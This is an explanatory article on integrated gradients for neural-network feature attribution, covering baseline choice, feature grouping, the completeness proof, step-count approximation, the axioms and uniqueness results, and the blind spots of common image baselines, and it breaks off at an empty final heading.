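# Integrated gradients and segment-based attribution: how the baseline and the grouping of features change the result

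## Feature attribution and the two choices it requires

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model. The model's input is a list of features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words), or the measurements in a heart recording. Each feature is given a number, called its attribution, for its share in that prediction. A large positive number means the feature raised the model's output, a large negative number means it lowered the output, and a number near zero means it made little difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presented integrated gradients, a method that computes attributions for neural networks by following the network's output as the input changes step by step from a reference input to the actual one.

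The most familiar examples come from image classifiers. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave a standard image network a photograph of several sheep, and its predictions included "cow". They then scored how much each pixel contributed to that prediction, and the high scores lay on the one black sheep. The network had recognised only the white sheep as sheep, perhaps because its training data held few black ones. Their method hides random parts of the image instead of using gradients, but it also gives every pixel an attribution. An image that displays these attributions is called a saliency map. To draw one, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, add up the scores of each pixel's colour channels, take the absolute value, and cap the top one per cent so that a few extreme pixels do not make the rest too faint to see. Because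 the signs are removed, the finished map does not show whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

For text, each word or token gets a score. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for explaining language models, and its first example is a classifier that sorts text into six emotions. The classifier labels the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joy, and "thrilled" gets most of the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. Integrated gradients gave high scores to "how many" in questions that need a number, as one would hope. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" counted towards classifying the question as "yes or no". Much of the method's practical appeal is that it can reveal accidental rules like this.

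### Logits and probabilities

Before anyone can divide an output among features, the output has to be a single number, and a classifier has two candidates for each class. Its last layer produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

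In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas showed how this affects attribution. A feature that raises all three logits by the same amount changes the first class's logit, perhaps strongly, but not that class's probability. Lerma and Lucas recommend using probabilities for integrated gradients, partly because training compares the probabilities, not the logits, with the right answers.

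There is also a case for explaining logits, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images to represent a class. The library of Poché and colleagues also explains logits by default. In the tests of *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods of the integrated-gradients type did better on logits. This result is some evidence against the advice of Lerma and Lucas, who argue from the formulas and add only a few illustrative images. The user has to state which output is being attributed, because logits and probabilities are different quantities and a correct attribution of one can look wrong to someone who expected the other.

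### Gradients and saturation

The obvious way to score a feature is to change it slightly and measure how much the output changes. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the features, so each weight is the change in output per unit change in its feature. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to any given input it is almost linear, and the gradient gives the weights of that local approximation. Each feature's entry in the gradient is the slope of the output with respect to that feature. If the slope is 3, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Simonyan and colleagues used the size of these slopes to draw one of the earliest saliency maps, which required only a single backward pass through the network.

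The gradient is therefore a measure of local sensitivity. It can miss a feature that matters a great deal, and Sundararajan and colleagues have a one-variable network that makes the failure plain:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. For x below 1, 1 − x is positive, so f(x) = 1 − (1 − x) = x. For x above 1, ReLU returns 0 and f(x) stays at 1.

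| x | f(x) | gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | undefined (the line bends here) |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output rises from 0 at the reference, x = 0, to 1 at the actual input, x = 2. Since x is the only feature, it must be responsible for the whole rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value, a common refinement, also gives 2 × 0 = 0.

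This flattening is called saturation, and it can occur without a sharp corner. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the example of the smooth function 1 − exp(−5x), which rises by about 0.993 from x = 0 to x = 1 but has a gradient of only about 0.034 at x = 1. Large networks saturate as well. Sturmfels and colleagues took Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and gradually changed its input from a reference image to the full photograph. The output for the correct class rose sharply early on and flattened well before the photograph was complete, since a slightly dimmed goldfinch is still plainly a goldfinch. The gradient at the full photograph therefore comes from the least informative part of the path. Integrated gradients collects gradients along the whole path from reference to input, including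 the part where the output rises.

### The baseline and the segment

Anyone who uses integrated gradients has to choose a baseline, the input where the integration path starts, and decide whether to attribute the model's output to individual features or to groups of features. Either choice can change the explanation without changing the model.

The starting point is the baseline x′, the reference input with which the actual input is compared. In the ReLU example the baseline was 0, and x received credit for a rise of 1. From a baseline of 0.5 the rise is only 0.5, and from a baseline of 1.5 there is no rise, so x correctly gets no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by comparing an outcome with what would have happened in the absence of the supposed cause. The baseline is supposed to represent that absence, or missingness. They propose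 a black image for object recognition and, for text, a row of zeros in place of each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network). They also advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, because the attributions then divide up the output itself rather than its difference from the baseline output.

Most models can't accept an input with a feature missing, so another value has to replace it. Setting a pixel to black, for example, doesn't remove it from the input, because black is also a colour.

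With two features, the baseline also affects how the credit is split between them. Sarpong and Commey use the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature one half, because the two have identical roles and changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change, so it gets 0 and the second gets the full 1. Both results are correct for their baselines, but a person who sees the attributions 0 and 1 without the baseline could easily conclude, wrongly, that the first feature is irrelevant to the model.

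The other choice is which units to score. A segment is any group of features scored together, such as an image region, a time interval or a passage of text. For images, many methods use superpixels, which are segments of adjacent pixels with similar colour or texture. An algorithm finds them without using the classifier under study. In *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation*, Barcelos, Belém and colleagues (2024) classified 59 methods and found no consensus on what makes a good superpixel. Most researchers want superpixels that follow the outlines of objects and are also compact and regular, but improving one of these properties often worsens another. Two reasonable algorithms can therefore divide the same photograph differently, which gives an attribution method different regions to score.

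For text, the units can be as small as a fragment of a word. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a blood pressure reading, 68/40, which tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens) often split into several pieces. A separate score for the slash does not help a doctor. The study compares models with three incompatible token vocabularies, so it scores whole words to keep the results comparable.

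Larger units have a drawback too, because a unit's score doesn't show which part of it mattered. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give an example in *CafGa*, an interactive tool for grouping words before scoring them. The language model GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who likes steak well done and refuses raw meat. It correctly answered no. When the text was scored by sentence, the two sentences with the decisive facts scored highest, but each also held other material, so the user could not tell whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the *only* dish. The user then made phrases such as "signature and only dish" into separate segments, and these received high scores.

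The model and its answer were the same in both rounds, but the second explanation was much more informative. It also scored higher on the tool's check against the model's behaviour, at 0.96 compared with 0.77. The user may have divided the text knowing what they hoped to find, and Boyle and colleagues included the check partly to guard against such confirmation bias.

### Deletion and insertion

Their check adapts two standard tests, deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed for images. Deletion replaces features with a fill value such as grey, starting with the highest attribution, and tracks the model's output for the class. A steep early fall is a good sign. Insertion starts from an empty or heavily blurred input and restores features in the same order, so a steep early rise is a good sign. Both tests aim to measure faithfulness, which is how well attributions reflect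 what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Stability is how little attributions change when something that should not matter changes, such as the random seed used in training, which *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) names as one possible source of skewed scores. A half-deleted photograph is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the model's training data, so the model's output and gradients may mean little there. This weakens both the deletion and insertion tests.

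Even so, such tests show roughly how much the baseline affects the result. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines for ordinary integrated gradients, using one image network and 500 images. The score on DiffID, a test where higher is better, nearly doubled from 0.156 with an all-zero image to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. An image of uniform average colour scored 0.272.

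## How integrated gradients computes its scores

Integrated gradients needs a network output F (the probability of one class, say), an input x with features x₁, …, xₙ, and a baseline x′. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α marks a position on the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The network receives the baseline at α = 0 and the actual input at α = 1. At α = 0.5, every feature is halfway between its two values. With a black baseline, the points on this line are copies of the photograph that get brighter as α increases. The term ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at a given point, and the integral averages that slope over the line. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the difference between the feature's values in the input and the baseline. The score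 is this difference times the average slope, so a feature with the same value in both always gets 0.

The saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of 1 over the first half of the line from the baseline 0 to the input 2, and a slope of 0 over the second half. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

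For the two-feature function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the points on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 3) have the form (2α, 3α).

- The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 3α on the line. Its average is 1.5, and x₁ travels 2, so x₁ gets 3.
- The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is 2α on the line. Its average is 1, and x₂ travels 3, so x₂ also gets 3.

The scores add up to 6, the output at (2, 3). Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the input would have given scores of 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the output.

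### Why the scores add up

The match between the total and the output is no accident of this example. Completeness, the property that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), follows from two standard results of calculus. Write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at position α, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes along the line is the sum of each feature's slope times that feature's speed:

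g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0). On the right-hand side, the integral of the i-th term is exactly IGᵢ. Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Networks with ReLUs have kinks where no slope exists, so the original paper required only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this condition is too weak to guarantee that integrating the slope gives the change in output. Cantor's staircase, for example, is a continuous curve that rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 at almost every point, so the integral of its slope is 0. Their repaired proof assumes that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which common networks satisfy. It also assumes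 that slopes exist at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

That last condition can fail even for a function as simple as max(x₁, x₂). The two features are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so neither partial derivative exists there. Software still returns numbers because it follows a fixed convention for ties, but the formula does not determine them.

### Approximating the integral

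For most networks nobody can write the integral down in closed form, so software samples the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and take the slope at the end of each one, a right-hand sum:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

For x₁x₂ with 4 steps, the sampled positions are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their average is 0.625 instead of the exact 0.5, so each feature gets 3.75.

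| Steps | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total | Error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 20 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 6.3 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 6.06 | 1% |
| exact | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The totals are too high because the slopes rise along the line and the rule uses the value at the end of each step. A left-hand sum is too low, giving 4.5 with 4 steps.

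*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) shows that the total from the right-hand rule with m steps is off by at most L‖x − x′‖²/(2m), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between baseline and input and L limits how quickly the gradient can change along the line. In the example, L is 1 and the squared distance is 4 + 9 = 13, so the bound is 6.5/m, close to the actual error of 6/m. Doubling the number of steps halves the error. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at every kink, so no finite L exists and the bound is at best a rough guide.

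Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′), and to add steps if the two do not match. Their translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they explain by its strong nonlinearity.

Later measurements suggest that the lower end of that range is too low for large networks. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, ran InceptionV3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 photographs. The total was off by 71 per cent on average with 16 steps, 37 per cent with 32, 17 per cent with 64 and 6.6 per cent with 128. Language models can need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps and settled on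 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 baselines for a language model, with 2,048 points for each of five baselines and 512 for each of the other 123, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations before any checks or repeated runs.

More steps take more time, so *GNN-VIEW* (2026), an interactive tool for inspecting Earth-system models, has to balance completeness against the delay before an explanation appears. With four steps, the completeness gap still varied considerably from case to case.

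### When the total is right and the scores are wrong

Checking completeness takes little computation, but it can miss large errors. If one pixel's score is 0.4 too high and another's is 0.4 too low, the errors cancel in the total. Swain and Singhi note that the error in the total is therefore only a lower bound on the sum of the absolute errors in the individual scores.

The error from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps was hard to measure until the exact value could be computed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to compute it for networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling. Along a straight line, such a network consists of finitely many linear pieces. The algorithm finds where each piece begins and ends, multiplies the piece's constant gradient by the change in each feature over that piece, and adds up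 the results. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested the usual approximation on three networks that classify small photographs, using a black baseline and enough steps for the attributions to sum to about the right total. The attributions still differed from the exact ones by 25 to 45 per cent on average. This is the best available evidence that individual scores can be wrong even when the completeness check passes, although three small image networks can't show how large the problem is in a language model.

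The trapezoidal rule averages the slopes at the two ends of each step, and for x₁x₂ it gives the exact answer in a single step. Sotoudeh and Thakur found it considerably more accurate than the left-hand sum, even with fewer samples. DEEL's *Integrated Gradients*, part of a library of explanation methods, uses this rule.

Gauss-Legendre integration chooses both the positions and the weights of the sample points. With m points, it is exact whenever the slope along the line is a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or less. To use this property, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, built a network for graph data in which a quadratic function replaces each ReLU. This makes the whole network a polynomial of known degree, and a network with three such blocks needs four points for an exact result. Ordinary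 networks are not polynomials, so exactness is not guaranteed. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, an implementation for the PyTorch framework, uses Gauss-Legendre with 50 steps by default and reports the completeness gap only on request.

The sample points can also go where the gradient changes fastest. For InceptionV3 with a black baseline, that is at about α = 0.1, where the photograph becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. Swain and Singhi estimated the best positions from 200 images and reused them for the rest. The average gap fell from 71 to 40 per cent with 16 steps, but only from 6.6 to 6.5 per cent with 128. That may be why *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), which also concentrates samples where the output changes, reports a clear benefit for its own variant and only a minor one for ordinary integrated gradients. With a few hundred steps, choosing the positions this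 way probably helps little.

A more direct check is to compute the scores again with many more steps and see whether they change. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) did this for a related method that credits routes through a network's internal units. The total was already within 1 per cent with 8 steps. With 64 steps, the individual contributions differed from those at 512 by less than a hundredth of their typical size, so 64 steps were ample for that network, but the number needed has to be measured for each network.

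### The axioms

Using more steps brings the scores closer to the formula's exact values, but this isn't evidence that the formula is a good one. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle the question, because no test they could think of separated faults in the attribution from faults in the model or effects of altering the data. They relied instead on axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution method should have.

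Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this in the saturation example. Integrated gradients satisfies it because the unchanged features get 0, so by completeness the changed feature's score equals the whole difference in output.

Implementation invariance requires the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function, however differently their builders wired them. For instance,

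- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

have equal outputs for every input. From (0, 0) to (3, 1), integrated gradients gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both cases. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer, give different answers for the two versions. They replace slopes with finite differences, and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general.

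Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of the models' attributions, such as 0.7 times one network's plus 0.3 times another's. The dummy axiom requires a score of 0 for any feature that never affects the output. Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

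The equal split of 3 and 3 in the product example comes from the exponents of x₁ and x₂, not from the symmetry axiom. Swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes the output, but the axiom also requires them to have equal values at the input, and theirs are 2 and 3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that when a function is a product of powers of the inputs' differences from the baseline, integrated gradients divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. Both exponents in x₁x₂ are 1, so each input gets half. In x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, x₁ would get 100/101 of the total.

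### Path methods and cost sharing

The proof of completeness nowhere depends on the line being straight. Let γ(α) be any reasonably smooth path from x′ to x, with γᵢ(α) as the value of feature i at position α. The general formula is

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × dγᵢ/dα dα

where dγᵢ/dα is the speed at which feature i changes. Sundararajan and colleagues call methods of this form path methods. On a straight line the speed is constant at xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the original formula returns.

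All path methods satisfy completeness, but they divide the credit differently. For the function x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), a path that raises x₁ to 2 before raising x₂ to 3 gives all 6 units of credit to x₂, because x₂ is 0 while x₁ moves and the output stays at 0. The opposite order gives all 6 to x₁. Lerma and Lucas picture the path inside the rectangle between baseline and input, where the area below the path is the score of x₁ and the area above it is the score of x₂. The straight diagonal cuts the rectangle in half, so each feature gets 3. Later methods use curved paths to avoid regions where the gradient is noisy.

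With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients is the same calculation as the Aumann-Shapley method from economics, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, decades before integrated gradients. In a cost-sharing problem, F is the cost of a project, such as a shared water supply, and each xᵢ is one participant's demand. The method scales all demands up from zero in fixed proportion, so they follow a straight line from the baseline to x. Each participant pays their demand times the average marginal cost along that line.

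The main alternative to integrated gradients is the Shapley value, which also comes from game theory. It is calculated by switching features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each switch, and averaging each feature's changes over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), where the output is 1.

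- On the straight line x₂ is always three times x₁, so the minimum is always x₁. Its slope is 1 throughout and that of x₂ is 0. Integrated gradients gives x₁ everything.
- If x₁ switches first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and x₂ then gets the full rise of 1. In the other order x₁ gets it. The Shapley value gives each feature ½.

They concede that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective". One can argue for (1, 0) because x₁ is the bottleneck and a small change in x₂ wouldn't affect the output, or for (½, ½) because the output would be 0 without x₂. Along the straight line, x₂ is never the smaller input, so integrated gradients doesn't capture the output's dependence on it.

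The Shapley value takes more computation than integrated gradients. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! possible orders, and following even one order takes 10,000 calls to the network. The Shapley value also requires inputs that mix baseline and actual pixel values, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these out-of-distribution inputs distort the result.

### Is integrated gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms?

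The original paper made two uniqueness claims that turned out to be false as stated. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry.

The claim about path methods relied on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) noted in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds in a network, where a pixel may lower the output. Friedman's theorem also covers only monotone paths, along which no feature's value reverses direction.

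Their counterexample uses x₁x₂ again, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0), along a path that passes through (0, 1) and then (1, 1). On the first leg, x₁ is 0, so the output stays at 0 and neither feature gets any score. On the second, x₁ rises to 1 while x₂ is 1, so x₁ gets 1. On the last, x₂ returns to 0 while x₁ is 1, so x₂ gets −1. The scores sum to 0, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But x₂ has a negative score even though its value is the same in the baseline and the input, and raising either feature never lowers the output. No monotone path, or average of monotone paths, can give x₂ a negative score here.

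Lundstrom and colleagues close the gap in the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both belong to this group, so these axioms are not enough to choose between them.

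The claim about symmetry failed because the axiom applies only when two features share the same values at both ends. Lerma and Lucas built a path that is straight in that case and bends in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have a simpler one for inputs between 0 and 1, in which feature i travels as

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), this path gives 0.1 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂, while the straight line gives 0.25 to each. The path still satisfies the symmetry axiom. Lerma and Lucas see no reason to abandon the straight line, but *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) presents a method for practical use that bends its path according to the model's gradients, and proves that this method also preserves symmetry.

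Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved several sets of assumptions that do single out integrated gradients:

| General requirements | Requirements that single out integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| one monotone path | symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| linearity, completeness, dummy | symmetric monotonicity |
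| none | credit by exponent for products of powers, continuity |

Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when units change, for example when both the model and the data are converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This excludes the bent path above, whose exponent depends on the size of the change from baseline to input and therefore on the units. It also allows symmetry to apply more widely. Changing units can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input that differs from it in every feature into all ones. All features then have equal values at both ends of the path, so symmetry applies to every interchangeable pair and only the straight line remains.

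Proportionality applies to models whose output depends only on the sum of the features. With a baseline of zero, it requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value, as when investors pool their money and divide the return according to what each put in. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), where the output is 64, integrated gradients gives 16 and 48, which matches the one-to-three ratio of the inputs. The Shapley value gives 19 and 45, which does not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that the requirement seems more natural for investors than for the inputs of a network.

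Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is nowhere greater than another's, whether in the same model or a different one, its credit per unit of change is not greater either. A feature that does not change gets 0. Networks with kinks require either a version of this condition that doesn't use derivatives or the extra assumption of non-decreasing positivity. The last row of the table adds a continuity condition, which requires that as polynomial approximations of a smooth model improve, their attributions approach the model's.

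These theorems are sound, but how strongly they support using the method depends on whether the deciding axiom suits the application. A user who thinks x₁ and x₂ should get equal credit in x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ has a reason to reject the rule about exponents, and therefore integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reach a similar conclusion and think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

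### What the axioms leave open

The axioms do not require attributions to remain stable when the input changes slightly. Lundstrom and colleagues show that integrated gradients can be extremely sensitive to such changes when a network contains ReLUs or maxima. For max(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0, 0), the method attributes the whole output to x₁ at the input (1, 0.99) and to x₂ at (0.99, 1), although the output is 1 both times. They also prove a limit on how fast the attributions can change when the gradient changes gradually.

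The axioms also take the baseline as given. Each describes how to divide F(x) − F(x′) once someone has chosen x′, and integrated gradients satisfies them for every x′ for which the integral exists. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives scores of 3 and 3, while (1, 1) gives 2 and 3, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either. Proportionality mentions a baseline of zero, but only to specify how the credit is divided there, not to justify choosing it. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report the baseline and the path with any attribution.

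The axioms don't determine which baseline to use, so the choice needs another justification. Following the advice to pick one with an output near zero is not enough either. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with an adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope in this way until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. As a baseline for explaining "elephant", this image would pass the near-zero test and satisfy every axiom, but the attributions could still contain traces of the altered microscope.

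## What a fixed baseline hides and shows

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average slope by its difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A feature equal to its baseline value therefore gets a score of exactly 0, however much the model depends on it, and a feature close to its baseline value gets a small score unless its average slope is large. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with a black baseline, a dark pixel at 0.1 needs nine times the average slope of a bright pixel at 0.9 to get the same score.

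In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) apply integrated gradients with a black baseline to a photograph of a black beetle. The centre of the beetle gets no attribution, and the map highlights bright pixels in the background instead. The network may recognise the beetle by its surroundings, but the map is poor evidence of this, because pure black pixels score 0 with this baseline in any network.

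*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. One patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zeros baseline, blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk. The other features divide up the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the baseline's, which may be small because the baseline also has a blood sugar of 0.

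This behaviour is deliberate, because a missing feature should not get credit. It becomes a problem when the baseline value carries information, as black does in a picture of a beetle or 0 does in a blood test result.

### One function, three baselines

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3) shows how much the scores can change. If x₁ is a price and x₂ is the number of units sold, the output, 6, is the revenue.

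| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the price | Score of the units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With the baseline (1, 1), the points on the line are (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The slope with respect to the price is the number of units, which averages 2, and the price rises by 1, so its attribution is 2. The slope with respect to the number of units is the price, which averages 1.5, and the number of units rises by 2, so its attribution is 3. With the baseline (0, 3), the number of units doesn't change, so its attribution is 0. The slope with respect to the price is 3 along the whole line, and the price rises by 2, so its attribution is 6.

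All three sets of scores add up to the difference in output, so all three pass the completeness check, but they explain different changes. Starting from (1, 1) compares this month with a month in which the shop sold one unit at a price of 1. Starting from (0, 3) compares it with a month in which the shop gave three units away, and in that comparison the price accounts for the whole rise. Revenue still depends on units, even though their score there is 0. One more unit would add 2 to the revenue, and with no units there would be no revenue.

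### The usual single baselines

People have proposed several all-purpose baselines for images. The table gives the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ for dark, mid-grey and bright pixels under each baseline with a simple formula, taking 0.5 as the mean colour.

| Baseline | Dark pixel (0.1) | Mid-grey pixel (0.5) | Bright pixel (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| White | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Mean colour | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
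| Maximum distance | −0.9 | 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.9 |
| One uniform-noise image | −0.9 to 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.9 |

A black baseline sets every colour channel of every pixel to 0, on the assumption that a missing pixel is dark. This biases attribution towards bright pixels. Zeros are also the usual default for other data, but their meaning depends on how the data were prepared. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that normalising the inputs by subtracting the mean makes a zero baseline the average state. An all-zeros image can therefore be black for one network and grey for another.

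Unlike a black baseline, a white baseline suits dark objects on a pale background but hides pale objects. A baseline of any other single colour hides the parts of an object that have that colour.

The mean baseline treats a missing feature as a typical one. For images it is often one flat colour, the average of each channel, so pixels of about that colour get little credit. With other data it can also combine values that never occur together. Higgs and colleagues illustrate the loss of credit near the mean with a network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system a short time ahead. The system is a set of three equations that weather scientists use as a standard example of chaos, and its states trace a shape like a butterfly with two wings. Between the wings, where x and y are both close to 0, a tiny change in either can send the system into the other wing, and the gradients of the forecast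 are at their largest. Integrated gradients with the mean state as its baseline gives every variable a low score there. The distance factor is probably the main reason, since x and y also average about 0 over the whole butterfly. Higgs and colleagues generally accept low scores near the mean, because near-average conditions do little to explain a departure from the average forecast. But these scores would badly mislead a forecaster who wants to know which measurement most needs to be accurate.

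A blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. It treats missing information as lost detail, which is close to how people think of an image with its information removed. This biases attributions towards edges and fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when the image is blurred. The inside of the black beetle would stay black under a narrow blur, so the blurred baseline can hide it too. A wider blur would mix in the background, but the user has to choose the width. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses one width in its tests and calls such settings "somewhat arbitrary".

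The maximum-distance baseline is meant to eliminate blind spots. It replaces each pixel value with whichever end of the permitted range is farther away, so dark pixels become white and bright ones become black. Every value then differs from the baseline by at least half the range. However, the baseline no longer represents missingness in any sense. It is a high-contrast negative of the photograph that keeps many of the object's outlines, and the scores explain the difference in the model's output between the photograph and this negative.

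The last option is an image of random noise. The uniform version draws each pixel value at random from the whole range, so a missing pixel is treated as one that could have had any value. Some of these values will be close to the actual ones, and those pixels get little credit, which leaves speckles in the map. Kapishnikov and colleagues add that the map changes with every run and that the random weights can create patterns with no basis in the model. The Gaussian version adds noise to the photograph itself. With strong noise it approaches the uniform version. With weak noise the network may still recognise the object in the baseline, which leaves little difference in output to explain. Averaging over many noise images reduces the effect of chance but takes more computation.

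### Black and white together

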